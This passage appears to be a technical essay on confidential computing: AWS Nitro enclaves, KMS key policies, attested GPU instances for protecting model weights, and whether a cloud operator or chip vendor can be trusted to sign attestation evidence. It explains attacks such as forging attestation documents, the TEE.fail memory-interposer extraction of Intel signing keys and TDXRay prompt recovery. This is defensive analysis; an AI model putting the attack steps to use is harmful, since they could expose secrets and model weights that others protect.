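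Trail of Bits suggests having the enclave check the policy. The developer puts a hash of the approved policy in the image and publishes the full text. Before using the key, the enclave asks KMS for the current policy and compares the hashes. As described, this can't work for a policy that contains PCR0, because the policy's hash depends on PCR0, and PCR0 depends on the image that contains the hash. A developer can avoid this by leaving PCR0 blank in the approved text and having the enclave insert its own PCR0 before comparing that text with the current policy.

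The company could still change the policy just after the check. To prevent this, it can add a statement that denies PutKeyPolicy to everyone. KMS normally rejects a policy that would stop the caller from changing it again, but AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* documents an option to bypass this safeguard. With that statement in place, nobody can add the PCR0 of a new version, so even a security fix would require a new KMS key and some way for the old enclave to hand over its data.

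A frozen policy also doesn't show every permission. A grant from before the freeze would remain in force, and a key that the owner shares through AWS Resource Access Manager can have an additional policy, which PutKeyPolicy can't change. A denial in the frozen policy should override both, but only for the operations it lists. An enclave that checks its own key should therefore also look for grants and the additional policy. It could instead create the KMS key itself, with the frozen policy in place from the start.

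Even then, AWS support may be able to change the policy, since AWS tells customers whose key has become unmanageable to contact support to regain access. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS authenticates these requests, and doubts that staff check whether the key belongs to an enclave. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes how an account administrator excluded by a key policy could get support to reset the policy.

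Wittig thinks AWS shouldn't be able to reset key policies. That would suit the diary's users, but an owner who made a mistake could lose their data permanently, and many ordinary customers would probably prefer the reset. Wittig's other suggestion, leaving all permissions to IAM, would be a bad choice for an enclave's key because it brings back the flaw in the ACCOUNT statement.

Public monitoring would at least reveal a change to the key policy. Trail of Bits recommends it but knows of no public log of KMS key policies that outsiders can verify. CloudTrail isn't such a log, because the account's owner controls access to it.

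*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a different kind of key service, built by Google, which itself runs in a protected environment. Its software and data access policies both go into a public log, and a user's device encrypts data only after checking proofs that the log contains them. Anyone can trace the logged hashes back to source code. The design doesn't prevent leaks through side channels such as the length of encrypted data, or attacks that add fake users' data to the results, but a user at least knows which policy applied when the data left the device.

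### KMS or a key server of one's own

A relying party can also run its own key server, using the challenge and response described earlier. The two options differ in several ways.

| | KMS | Self-run key server |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | AWS maintains the code | The relying party writes the code or chooses a library |
| Freshness | Accepts documents up to five minutes old | Can require a nonce that works only once |
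| Link to the request | None | Can require a hash of the request in the user data |
| Encrypting the reply | RSA only | Any suitable method |
| Accepted evidence | Nitro enclaves and NitroTPM | Whatever the relying party chooses |
| Who can change the rules | The key's administrators, and AWS support in some cases | The server's administrators |
| Protecting the top-level key | AWS's hardware security modules | The relying party's responsibility |

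KMS is probably the better choice for a company that releases its own secrets to its own enclaves. The company avoids the many small errors that make a homemade verifier accept forged documents, and AWS keeps copies of each key in several data centers within a region. TLS and a careful policy deal with most of the weaknesses that Trail of Bits found.

The owner of a secret can also keep the KMS key in its own AWS account and let a role in another company's account call Decrypt. PutKeyPolicy doesn't work across accounts, so the other company's administrators can't change the key policy, whatever permissions they have in their own account.

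A self-run server makes more sense if each release needs its own decision, for example because a customer has paid for 100 runs of a program. The server can count the runs and give each request a new nonce, whereas KMS would accept the same document repeatedly for five minutes. The relying party can also put the server outside AWS, so that AWS doesn't both hold the key and sign the evidence. But a server that releases keys is an attractive target for attackers, and if it goes down, no new enclave can start work.

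Some designs use both. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running containers in protected virtual machines. Its preferred method is to forward each workload's attestation report and public key to a service the customer runs, which encrypts the requested key to that public key. If the customer has no such service, a proxy in the system attests itself to the customer's existing key management service, receives the key in plaintext and passes it on. This fallback is for the many cloud services that can release a key to an authenticated client but can't encrypt it to an arbitrary outside public key. It is easier to adopt, but the customer has to trust the proxy with every key that passes through it.

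Turnkey doesn't use an external key service. According to AWS, it runs key generation, signing and its policy engine inside its own enclaves. An account administrator therefore can't obtain the keys by rewriting a KMS policy, but Turnkey needs its own way to restore an enclave's keys after a restart, which KMS would otherwise handle.

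## Protecting model weights on GPU instances

An enclave has only processor cores, memory and a vsock, so it can't run a model that needs a GPU, but some small models don't need one. In an example from AWS, an enclave decrypts the weights of a medical language model and serves it with llama.cpp, which can run models on ordinary processors. Text questions reach the enclave over the vsock. Users upload images to storage, and the parent instance fetches them and passes them to the enclave. The parent can read any image the user hasn't encrypted for the enclave, but it never has access to the decrypted weights.

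The largest models can't practically run inside a Nitro enclave. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) describes new GPU instances that suit models of up to about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up a terabyte, and CPUs would be far too slow to run it. The owner therefore has to attest the whole GPU instance.

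### How one register covers every file

An ordinary instance boots in stages from a disk that its administrator can edit. For attestation to be useful, a few register values must reflect every file on that disk. AWS's attestable AMIs achieve this with a unified kernel image (UKI), a single boot file that contains the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk and the kernel's command line.

The image builder works from the files towards the register:

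1. A build tool packs the operating system, the GPU driver and the application into a read-only file system.
2. dm-verity, a feature of Linux, computes one root hash for the whole file system.
3. The build tool writes this root hash into the kernel command line and puts the command line into the UKI.
4. An AWS program, `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute`, reads the UKI and calculates the register values that an instance should have after booting it.

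Before the operating system starts, the instance's UEFI firmware hashes the UKI and extends PCR4 with the result. Changing even one file changes the root hash, and therefore the command line, the UKI and PCR4.

dm-verity gets its root hash from a tree. With its usual settings, it hashes every 4 KiB block of the file system, packs the 32-byte hashes into new blocks, and hashes those in turn until one block remains. Each block holds 128 hashes, so a 2 GiB file system has 524,288 data blocks, then 4,096 blocks of hashes, then 32, then 1. The root hash is the hash of that last block. The kernel checks each block against the tree when it reads it, so it doesn't have to hash the whole disk at boot. An administrator who edits the disk while the instance is running causes a read error.

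AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists what the registers hold. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Register | Contents | Use to a relying party |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0, PCR1 | Constant values in place of firmware measurements | None |
| PCR4 | The boot binaries, including the UKI | Identifies one build |
| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy | Identifies who may sign builds |
| PCR12 | Any command line passed to the UKI from outside | Reveals an attempt to override the built-in one |
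| PCR15 | Left to the operating system | Can record data loaded after boot |

PCR12 matters because the firmware can pass the UKI a command line in addition to the one inside it. If the UKI accepted a command line with a different root hash, it could boot from a different file system without changing PCR4. AWS therefore says to check PCR4 and PCR12 together if Secure Boot is off.

With Secure Boot on, the firmware runs only binaries signed under an approved certificate. If the model company installs its own certificate as the only approved one, it can pin PCR7 and update the image without changing the PCR7 value. As with an enclave's PCR8, the weakness is that old images still pass until the company changes the certificate. The customer, whose prompts are at risk, should pin PCR4 and PCR12. Pinning a PCR7 value from an instance with Secure Boot off is useless, because other images with Secure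 Boot off can have the same value.

Anyone who has worked with enclaves could misread the registers on an attested instance, because the same numbers have different meanings. PCR0 identifies an enclave's whole image but is the same on every attested instance, so a checker that compared only a PCR0 value copied from a test instance would accept any attested instance. PCR4 identifies an enclave's parent instance, but on an attested instance it identifies the software. Both kinds of document chain to the same Amazon root, but a checker can tell them apart by the name of the field that holds the registers, which is `nitrotpm_pcrs` for instances and `pcrs` for enclaves.

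AWS keeps PCR0 and PCR1 constant so it can update the early boot code without breaking its customers' rules. As a result, a relying party can't tell which firmware version measured the UKI. Faulty firmware could record the wrong hash, and the attestation document would not show the error.

### Enclaves and attested instances compared

In another conference talk that Kazuya transcribed, AWS's presenters said that instance attestation brings enclave-like features to instances with GPUs. The attestation document is similar to an enclave's, but the software around the secret is very different.

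| | Nitro enclave | Attested instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | None | Whatever the instance type includes |
| What computes the main measurement | The hypervisor hashes the image file | Firmware inside the instance hashes the boot binary |
| Pinning one build | PCR0, with PCR1 and PCR2 | PCR4 and PCR12 |
| Pinning a signer | PCR8 | PCR7 |
| Unmeasured AWS code | Nitro firmware and hypervisor | The same, plus the instance's own firmware |
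| Network and disks | None, only the vsock | Both |
| Remote login | None unless the developer adds it | Possible unless the developer removes it |
| Registers in the document | Only locked ones | All, with their values at that moment |

In the December 2025 talk where Alex Graf set out the model company's problem, also transcribed by Kazuya, he said that enclaves are much easier to audit because they have few features. A reviewer can concentrate on the enclave's kernel, start-up program and single application. An attested GPU instance also has network services, storage drivers and NVIDIA's driver, parts of which NVIDIA supplies only as compiled files. A serious flaw in any of this code could expose the weights.

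The measurements describe how an instance booted. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the sample design keeps later file system changes in memory and discards them at restart. An attacker who broke into a running instance could therefore alter its settings without changing PCR4, and the instance would still produce valid attestation documents. The same is true of an enclave, but an attacker has more ways into an instance.

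Software can lock an enclave's spare registers but not a TPM's, so a program on an attested instance can extend PCR15 again just after obtaining a document. Enclave developers often record their own data in PCR16, the first register the enclave leaves to software. Under the TPM standard, however, ordinary software can reset a TPM's PCR16 and PCR23 to zero. A compromised program could therefore erase a record in either register, but it would have to restart the instance to erase one in PCR15.

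AWS supplies a sample image description for KIWI NG, a tool that builds machine images from such descriptions. According to AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*, the build needs at least 12 GB of storage and writes the expected PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 values to a file. The owner then uploads the disk image and registers it as an AMI with TPM support.

Graf's co-presenter Sudhir, an AWS solutions architect, also showed a recipe for Nix, which he pointed out supports reproducible builds, unlike KIWI NG. But he had removed the GPU drivers from his Nix version so that it would run on a cheaper machine. The GPU version he showed was built with KIWI NG, so a customer who rebuilt it might not get the same PCR4. Nix can probably build a GPU version too, and the model company should publish one if it wants customers to trust it with their prompts.

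### AWS's Mistral 7B demonstration

Sudhir showed in the talk how the model company could protect its weights in a customer's account, using Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, in place of the company's secret model. The file was about 4 GB, or between four and five bits per parameter, so the weights had already been compressed. At 16 bits per parameter, they would take up more than 14 GB.

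The application works like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the file with a data key and uploads it with an encrypted copy of that key.
2. The owner adds a condition to the KMS key's policy that permits decryption only for a document with the expected registers.
3. The customer starts the attestable AMI in its own account, on a G5 instance with an NVIDIA A10G GPU.
4. The application downloads both files and gets the data key from KMS as an enclave would, but with a document from NitroTPM.
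5. It decrypts the model, hashes it and extends PCR15 with the hash.
6. Ollama, a program for serving language models, loads the weights onto the GPU, and the customer can start chatting.

AWS's `nitro-tpm-attest` command requests the attestation document and accepts only RSA public keys, according to *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (AWS, 2025).

Sudhir didn't run the loading step live because it takes too long, and nobody on stage tried to steal the weights. The demonstration therefore shows how the parts fit together, but the argument for the system's security depends on its design.

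The hash in PCR15 is for customers who want to know which model is answering. They can compute the expected value from the model file's hash, in the same way as for a file that an enclave records in PCR16, provided nothing else has extended the register. Loading the same file again changes the value, because the new hash is combined with the existing value. The register shows only that the application loaded a file at some point since the last restart, so a customer who wants to be sure that the model is still in use has to read the application's code.

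For an open model, the customer can download the file and compute its hash. For a secret model, the company has to publish the hash, and the customer can check only that the file hasn't changed and that other customers have the same one. The customer can also encrypt its confidential records under its own KMS key, with a key policy that requires particular values of PCR4, PCR12 and PCR15, so that the instance can't read the records until it has loaded the right model.

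Developers shouldn't copy the application's basic setup into a real service. AWS's instructions start with the standard Amazon Linux image, turn on NitroTPM and have the developer log in to install everything. PCR4 on such an image should cover the boot files but not the rest of the disk, so an administrator could replace the application and still obtain the model key. The instructions also set conditions on PCR4 and PCR7 but not PCR12. AWS warns that the application doesn't separate the two parties or show how to build an isolated environment. It provides the KIWI NG and Nix recipes for building one.

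The recipes don't fix a second problem, which is that these instructions give the instance's role permission to call PutKeyPolicy. The instance can therefore remove the attestation condition it has to meet. Keeping the KMS key in the model company's own account avoids this.

### What the customer's administrator can still try

If the key is in the company's account and the image is built properly, the obvious attacks fail, much as they do against an enclave. An ordinary instance with the same role can't get the data key, and adding a login program to the image changes PCR4.

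The image needs much more care. Sudhir's recipe excludes OpenSSH, EC2 Instance Connect and the AWS Systems Manager agent, all of which let people log in. Attestation wouldn't catch one left in by mistake, because the expected values would come from the same flawed image. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer who builds the AMI is responsible for configuring it.

Even if the image has no login programs, an administrator can run code on the instance by supplying user data at launch, a script that many Linux images run at start-up. None of the registers AWS lists covers this script, so the image has to ignore it. The image should also leave out hibernation and crash dumps, which can write memory to a disk the administrator controls.

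The serving software is a harder problem. *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires direct access to its inputs and weights, because the computer multiplies them together. The weights must therefore be in usable form in the instance's memory or on the GPU, where the program that answers the customer's requests can read them. The customer can keep sending that program malformed requests, and a single bug that lets the customer read memory could be enough to expose the weights.

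Ordinary software features can expose the model weights. For example, Ollama's interface has a command that uploads a model to a registry. If the image gave the customer direct access to that interface, the customer might be able to make the instance upload the decrypted model. A safer image would put a small program in front of Ollama that forwards only prompts.

A customer can also collect many of the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. When a company serves a model from its own machines, it can look for customers who seem to be doing this. Here the prompts stay in the customer's account, where the company can't see them. The image could limit the number of prompts, but an in-memory counter would reset after each restart, so the company would also need its own key server to limit how often it releases the key.

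Detailed output can reveal some of the weights directly. For each new word or part of a word, a language model computes a list of scores

```
z = W·h
```

where h is the model's internal state and W is its last layer of weights. In Mistral 7B, h has 4,096 numbers and z has about 32,000, one for each entry in the vocabulary. All the score lists therefore lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. A customer who collected enough complete lists could work out this space, and with it W, up to an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. W accounts for less than 2% of the model's parameters, so this is far from a full theft, but attestation does nothing to prevent it. Returning only text, or only the few highest scores, makes the attack much harder.

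The image is also a risk to the customer, because the model company wrote it and could make it send the prompts out. Since the customer controls the account, it can set network rules that let the instance reach only KMS and the storage holding the model. These rules give the customer some protection that doesn't depend on the image, but they don't replace a review of it, since data might still leak through a permitted connection.

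### What the document contains about the GPU

A NitroTPM document has essentially the same fields as an enclave's, and none of them describes a GPU, so a relying party can't learn from it which GPU the instance has, what firmware the GPU runs or whether the GPU encrypts its memory. The document does cover the GPU driver, because the driver is part of the file system.

PCR2, which AWS labels as extended or pluggable executable code, is the closest match among the registers. On an ordinary PC, it measures code that an expansion card supplies for the main processor to run at boot, but not the firmware that runs on the card itself. AWS doesn't include PCR2 among the registers for validating an attestable AMI.

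AWS nonetheless says that its operators have no mechanism for accessing data that customers send to a GPU. AWSInsider (2024) reported the same promise in April 2024 for instance types including the G5 family used in Sudhir's demonstration. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says that the design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators, and presents attestable AMIs as cryptographic proof of what is running. That proof covers the software on the main processor, but for the GPU the relying party has only AWS's description of its design. Whether that description is enough for a relying party that wants protection from AWS itself is a separate question.

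The gap probably matters less against the customer's administrator, because the administrator can reach the GPU only through the instance. The administrator could try to rent the same physical server beforehand, alter the GPU's firmware, and then start the attested instance on it. This would work only if the administrator got past the signature checks on NVIDIA's firmware and AWS didn't restore the GPU between uses. That seems difficult, but a relying party couldn't detect the attack from the attestation document.

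Other systems do measure the GPU. NVIDIA offers a protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. Attestation in this mode covers the configuration of the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The mode requires a processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines. Intel can check a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together, including the H100 and the newer B200 (Intel, 2026). The A10G in AWS's demonstration belongs to a generation that predates confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs.

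In principle, a program on an attested instance could get a signed attestation report from a newer GPU and put a hash of the report in the user data field. The relying party would then check Amazon's signature and NVIDIA's. This would work only if AWS let customers use the GPU's attestation features, and AWS's instructions for NitroTPM don't describe such a setup.

AWS has at least planned to protect the connection to the GPU. In the April 2024 announcement, it said it would offer an end-to-end encrypted path for AI data on instances with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs or Trainium2, AWS's own AI chip. When AWS released instance attestation in September 2025, it said the feature covered instances with AI chips and GPUs but didn't mention encryption between the processor and the GPU. Even if the encrypted path now exists, the attestation document has no entry confirming that a given instance uses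 it.

### Mantle, Amazon's own use of instance attestation

Many companies use AI models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for sending prompts to models it hosts, and never start a GPU instance themselves. Bedrock runs on an engine called Mantle, which AWS (2026) describes as a distributed system for serving large models. Customers can call Bedrock through two web addresses, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says both now lead to Mantle.

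AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published in December 2025, says that AWS operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. Mantle's machines have no SSH, Systems Manager sessions or serial consoles, and Mantle accepts only software updates that AWS has signed. Mantle uses EC2 instance attestation to create an unchangeable environment. Signed NitroTPM measurements back the services that handle model weights or run customers' prompts. Model providers have no access to the prompts either, because the models run in an account owned by Bedrock.

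The weights are very valuable. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* says that Bedrock offers recent GPT and Claude models through Mantle. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog calls Mantle's protection for model weights industry-leading. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* reported in May 2026 that AWS was making the same promise of no operator access for its European Sovereign Cloud.

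What AWS has published about Mantle isn't enough for a Bedrock customer to confirm any of this through attestation. The customer would need an attestation document from the machine that handles its prompts, tied to its own connection, along with the expected register values and the source code behind them. AWS's post provides none of these. The customer sends its prompts over an ordinary TLS connection, which shows only that it has reached an AWS service.

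The measurements can still be useful inside AWS. If a key for the weights is available only to an approved Mantle image, a single engineer can't get it by starting a modified copy. But AWS builds the image, approves the measurements, runs the machines and signs the documents, so this restriction protects against individual employees much better than against a decision by the company. AWS may give model companies more evidence in private, since they have the most to lose, though AWS doesn't mention this in its post.

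The post ends with a promise of more transparency. The Canadian AI company Cohere has set out a more concrete plan for Model Vault, its service for running models on customers' confidential data. In September, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere intends to publish all the serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. If AWS published Mantle's code and expected measurements and gave callers attestation documents, Bedrock customers could check Mantle much as the model company's customer can check an attested instance in its own account.

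## Deciding whether to trust the cloud operator as signer

The checks described so far establish that an attestation document's signature chains to Amazon's certificate authority. This gives a relying party strong protection against forgery by the customer operator, who can't access Amazon's keys, but much less against AWS, which controls them.

AWS might deceive a relying party because its managers decided to, because an intruder had taken over the right systems, or because a government ordered it to. The technical options for deceiving it are the same in all three cases.

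### How AWS could defeat attestation

Suppose the model company runs its own key server outside AWS, pins Amazon's root certificate and accepts only the PCR0 of its own enclave image.

AWS could certify a key that no genuine hypervisor has held. Someone at AWS would create a key pair on an ordinary computer and have the certificate authority issue a leaf certificate for it. They would request a nonce from the key server, write an attestation document containing the nonce, the expected register values and their own public key, and sign it. The server would return the model key encrypted to that public key, so AWS could decrypt it. If the encrypted weights are in AWS storage, AWS would then have the whole model without starting an enclave. Short certificate lifetimes would limit a thief but not AWS, which can issue a new certificate at any time.

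AWS could also run a hypervisor that reports false measurements. The hypervisor would start a doctored image, such as one that logs every prompt, and fill the registers with the genuine image's values. The Nitro boot checks wouldn't prevent this, because they compare the hypervisor with versions that AWS has approved. This method suits long-term spying, since the doctored enclave can keep serving customers normally. On an attested GPU instance, the firmware that hashes the boot binary also comes from AWS, so the false value could come from that firmware instead.

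Finally, AWS could issue an attestation document that is entirely accurate, including the measurements, and still read the enclave's memory. The hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine can reach, and a modified version could give itself access. Staff could also attach equipment to the server to read the memory.

The key server could not detect any of these cases. It only compares the few kilobytes of data it receives with each other and with values it stored in advance. The signature would match the leaf, the chain would end at the pinned root, and the registers and nonce would be the expected ones. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because AWS can sign any nonce. A reproducible build doesn't help either, because it only lets the company work out what value to look for. A public log of certificates might expose a falsely issued leaf, but it would not reveal a hypervisor that reads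 memory.

If the company keeps its key in KMS, AWS doesn't need to forge anything, since it runs the service that decides whether to decrypt.

### What changes when the chip vendor signs

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX give the signing role to the processor maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A small separate processor on the chip, the Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor never has this key, so it gets only ciphertext if it reads the virtual machine's memory. Hardware checks detect whether the hypervisor has swapped pages or restored old ones. The Secure Processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key that chains to AMD's root certificate.

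In principle, this blocks the software versions of all three attacks. The host can't get AMD to certify a key of its choice, takes no part in the measuring, and can't decrypt the memory it reads. AMD could still certify a false key or write Secure Processor firmware that reports false hashes.

AMD may not need to issue a false certificate. *TEE Anchor* notes that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which it is derived. For one kind of AMD key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), AMD keeps a separate seed for each cloud company and derives that company's signing keys from it.

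Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. But relying parties must still trust the cloud company, as the owner of the building, not to attack the hardware, even though they don't have to trust it as the operator of the hypervisor. A relying party that fears the company has no obvious reason to trust it in one role but not the other.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) argues that a cloud provider and a hardware maker would have to collude to break such a system. That is roughly right for attacks that use software to read a running machine's memory, but too strong for a key server that releases the model key to anyone with a valid report. An insider at the chip vendor could forge a report and obtain the key without the cloud's help, though they would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

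| Adversary | Nitro enclave | Virtual machine with chip-vendor attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer operator | Can't sign, and the hypervisor blocks access to memory | Can't sign, and can't log in if the image allows no logins |
| Rogue AWS employee | Has to get past AWS's internal controls | Has to defeat the processor's protection as well, or get physical access |
| AWS as a company | Can forge documents, falsify measurements or read memory | Can't sign, but could use a physical attack, a processor flaw or unmeasured software |
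| Chip vendor | Can't sign, but could put a backdoor in the processor | Can forge reports, and then needs the encrypted data |
| Thief with physical access | Has to reach a running server in an AWS data center | Can extract an Intel key from a server bought for the purpose, and use it elsewhere |

The difference between what a rogue employee could do and what the company could do is largest on Nitro. An employee would have to get past the internal controls on certificates, hypervisor releases or data centers, and other people at AWS might notice. The company has authority over all three. Judging whether the internal controls are good enough depends on the audits, proofs and contract terms that AWS offers as evidence.

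### Where other clouds fit

Huawei's QingTian enclaves follow the Nitro pattern closely. According to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*, the QingTian Hypervisor returns a CBOR document in a COSE_Sign1 structure, signed with the same algorithm as Nitro's. The certificate chain ends at Huawei Cloud's own root, which is named `huaweicloud.qingtian-enclaves` and can be valid for up to 30 years. Huawei could therefore deceive a relying party in the same ways as AWS. A company that serves its model on both clouds needs both roots. If the company's server ties each root to its own set of requests, each cloud can deceive the company only about enclaves the company would accept from that cloud.

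Microsoft's and Google's protected virtual machines produce evidence from AMD or Intel, but a service run by the cloud can check this evidence and issue a token, a short signed statement of the result. A relying party that looks only at the token is trusting the cloud as signer, much as it would with Nitro, because Microsoft could sign a false token just as AWS could sign a false attestation document.

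*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examines these services, along with AWS's SEV-SNP machines. Microsoft's token service runs in an Intel SGX enclave, but its code is closed, so users can only compare the enclave's measurement with a value that Microsoft publishes. They can skip the token and check AMD's report themselves, but the virtual machine can't request a new report directly. A layer of Microsoft software fetches one at boot and stores it, so a relying party can't put its own nonce in AMD's report.

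Microsoft has since published the source code of that layer. However, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that nobody can reproduce the build and match it to a running machine. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is hardware that isolates code from the rest of a computer.) The post also describes Google's Confidential Space, which runs containers and gives relying parties a token signed by Google.

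| Service | Who signs the evidence | Main part that outsiders can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro enclaves | AWS | Hypervisor and firmware |
| Huawei QingTian enclaves | Huawei Cloud | Hypervisor |
| AWS virtual machines with SEV-SNP | AMD | Operating system |
| Azure virtual machines with SEV-SNP | AMD for the boot report, Microsoft for tokens | Microsoft's layer and the guest firmware |
| Google virtual machines with SEV-SNP or TDX | AMD or Intel | Guest firmware |
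| Google Confidential Space | Google, for tokens | Google's checking service |

### What AMD's signature covers on AWS

An AWS customer who doesn't want Amazon to sign the evidence might use AWS's SEV-SNP instances. Eisoldt and colleagues found that a program in the virtual machine can get a report directly from the AMD hardware and include its own data in it, such as a nonce or a public key. They also found that AWS publishes the source of the virtual firmware, so anyone can rebuild it and reproduce the measurement, which wasn't possible with any of the Microsoft or Google offerings they reviewed.

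The report measures only the firmware, not the kernel, the rest of the operating system or the application. Customers can't supply their own firmware to extend the measurement, and turning on Secure Boot didn't change the reported value. AWS also processes each machine image with a closed-source tool before launch, and customers can't export the result to see what changed.

Someone at AWS could start an SEV-SNP instance with the usual firmware and a doctored operating system. The AMD hardware would sign a genuine report containing the usual measurement and whatever public key that system supplied. Any other AWS customer could do the same, so the model company would be less safe with a key server that checked only AMD's report than with one that checked a Nitro document.

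The customer can measure the operating system with NitroTPM, but NitroTPM runs outside the protected virtual machine, under the hypervisor's control, so Eisoldt and colleagues excluded it from their analysis. Attestable AMIs, which AWS released after the researchers had gathered their material, can reveal a change to the image, but they also depend on NitroTPM. A relying party that wants to know which program is running must therefore rely on AWS's signature again.

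The review found that all five offerings it studied left the cloud company as a trusted party, because of closed code or an unmeasured component. It considered the products superfluous for anyone who wants to avoid trusting the cloud company. That seems too harsh, since encrypted memory still stops an administrator who has only ordinary access to the hypervisor. But because the cloud company remains a trusted party, a relying party can't tell whom it is trusting from AMD's or Intel's name on the certificate alone.

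### The critics and AWS's reply

Trail of Bits warns that customers must trust AWS completely because it owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure. If AWS is compromised or malicious, the protection is gone. The firm contrasts this with SGX, where Intel holds the attestation keys and the cloud provider runs the machines.

Eisoldt and colleagues excluded Nitro Enclaves from their review. They assumed that a relying party trusts the hardware vendor but not the infrastructure provider, and Amazon is both for Nitro. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) raises the same objection to NitroTPM and similar products from Google and Microsoft, because the cloud provider guarantees their security.

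This objection matters in regulated work. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, Gematik, which sets requirements for Germany's digital health system, demands that some services use technical measures to keep infrastructure providers away from cryptographic keys. A Nitro attestation document would be weak evidence that AWS can't reach the keys, because AWS itself signs the document.

AWS doesn't deny that customers have to trust it. Wilson writes in his 2026 slides that "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust", and that the engineer's task is to make that trust justified. He lists cloud operators and insiders among the parties a customer might want protection from, and offers hardware isolation, attestation and the absence of operator access as the answer.

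Wilson is right that changing the signer doesn't remove the need for trust. A relying party that accepts AMD's reports depends on AMD's chip design, firmware and handling of keys. Intel designed SGX for desktop computers with one user, and cloud companies then put it on servers shared by strangers. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog otherwise critical of the field, treats Nitro as an exception to the bad habit of repurposing technology this way. Nitro was built for the cloud from the start, with a minimal hypervisor and dedicated resources for each enclave, so it avoided many of the problems that come from sharing a processor.

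Those problems are serious. The blog describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, which is supposed to stop a malicious host. A language model first looks up each piece of text in a table, and the host could watch which parts of the table the program read. This let the researchers recover the prompts without breaking the encryption.

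Wilson's point that everybody has to trust someone doesn't answer the main objection, because it doesn't show that one company in two roles is as good as two companies. A malicious host using TDXRay has to carry out a difficult attack, which software changes might prevent. On Nitro, a malicious host could change the hypervisor and read the prompts directly.

The reply is more convincing for customers who don't regard AWS as an adversary. Eisoldt and colleagues note that companies which pool data, for example to detect money laundering or develop drugs, often worry about one another but accept the cloud as a neutral party. The model company and its customer may be in the same position. In that case, Amazon's double role as operator and signer is a drawback only if Amazon has a reason to favor one of them.

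### How TEE.fail extracted Intel's keys

In the autumn of 2025, three physical attacks weakened the case for the chip-vendor design. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarize how TEE.fail works. Intel's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address gives the same ciphertext every time. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data has repeated, even without the encryption key. The researchers turned this into theft of an attestation key:

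1. They fitted an interposer to one memory module and connected it to an outdated logic analyzer, a device that records electrical signals.
2. They changed the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted would go to that module, and flushed the processor's caches to force it to use the memory.
3. They made Intel's own certification enclave produce a signature. Its code repeatedly looked up entries in a table, and each choice depended on a few bits of a one-time secret number, k.
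4. They matched the ciphertext of each lookup to a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries, which gave them k.

Anyone who knows k for an ECDSA signature can calculate the private key. In the notation of the earlier signature check, it is

```
d = (s·k − e)/r mod n
```

The researchers needed only one signature to recover the key of a server that Intel rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for any program on any machine. In one test described in the Ritual developer's post, a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

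The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The reported time is about 15 minutes in the post and three minutes in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

The attack also affected GPUs. With a forged Intel report, the researchers could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and run GPU work without protection. An owner could have checked both vendors' signatures and still sent a model's weights to an unprotected machine.

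The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine, but they don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's attestation keys are more exposed because SGX and TDX keep them in main memory.

However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to get the root secret behind AMD's chip-specific attestation keys on Milan, an older generation of server processors. The attackers ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting its firmware decryption, then used an access control flaw to read the secret from the chip's fuses. A cloud operator with such a chip wouldn't need to open the server. AWS's SEV-SNP reports use the VLEK, which comes from a seed that AMD holds, so the result doesn't automatically apply to AWS.

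### Whether the attacks favor operator signing

Intel and AMD both say they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing chips through an update. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical access. Schneier disagrees, saying that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to handle.

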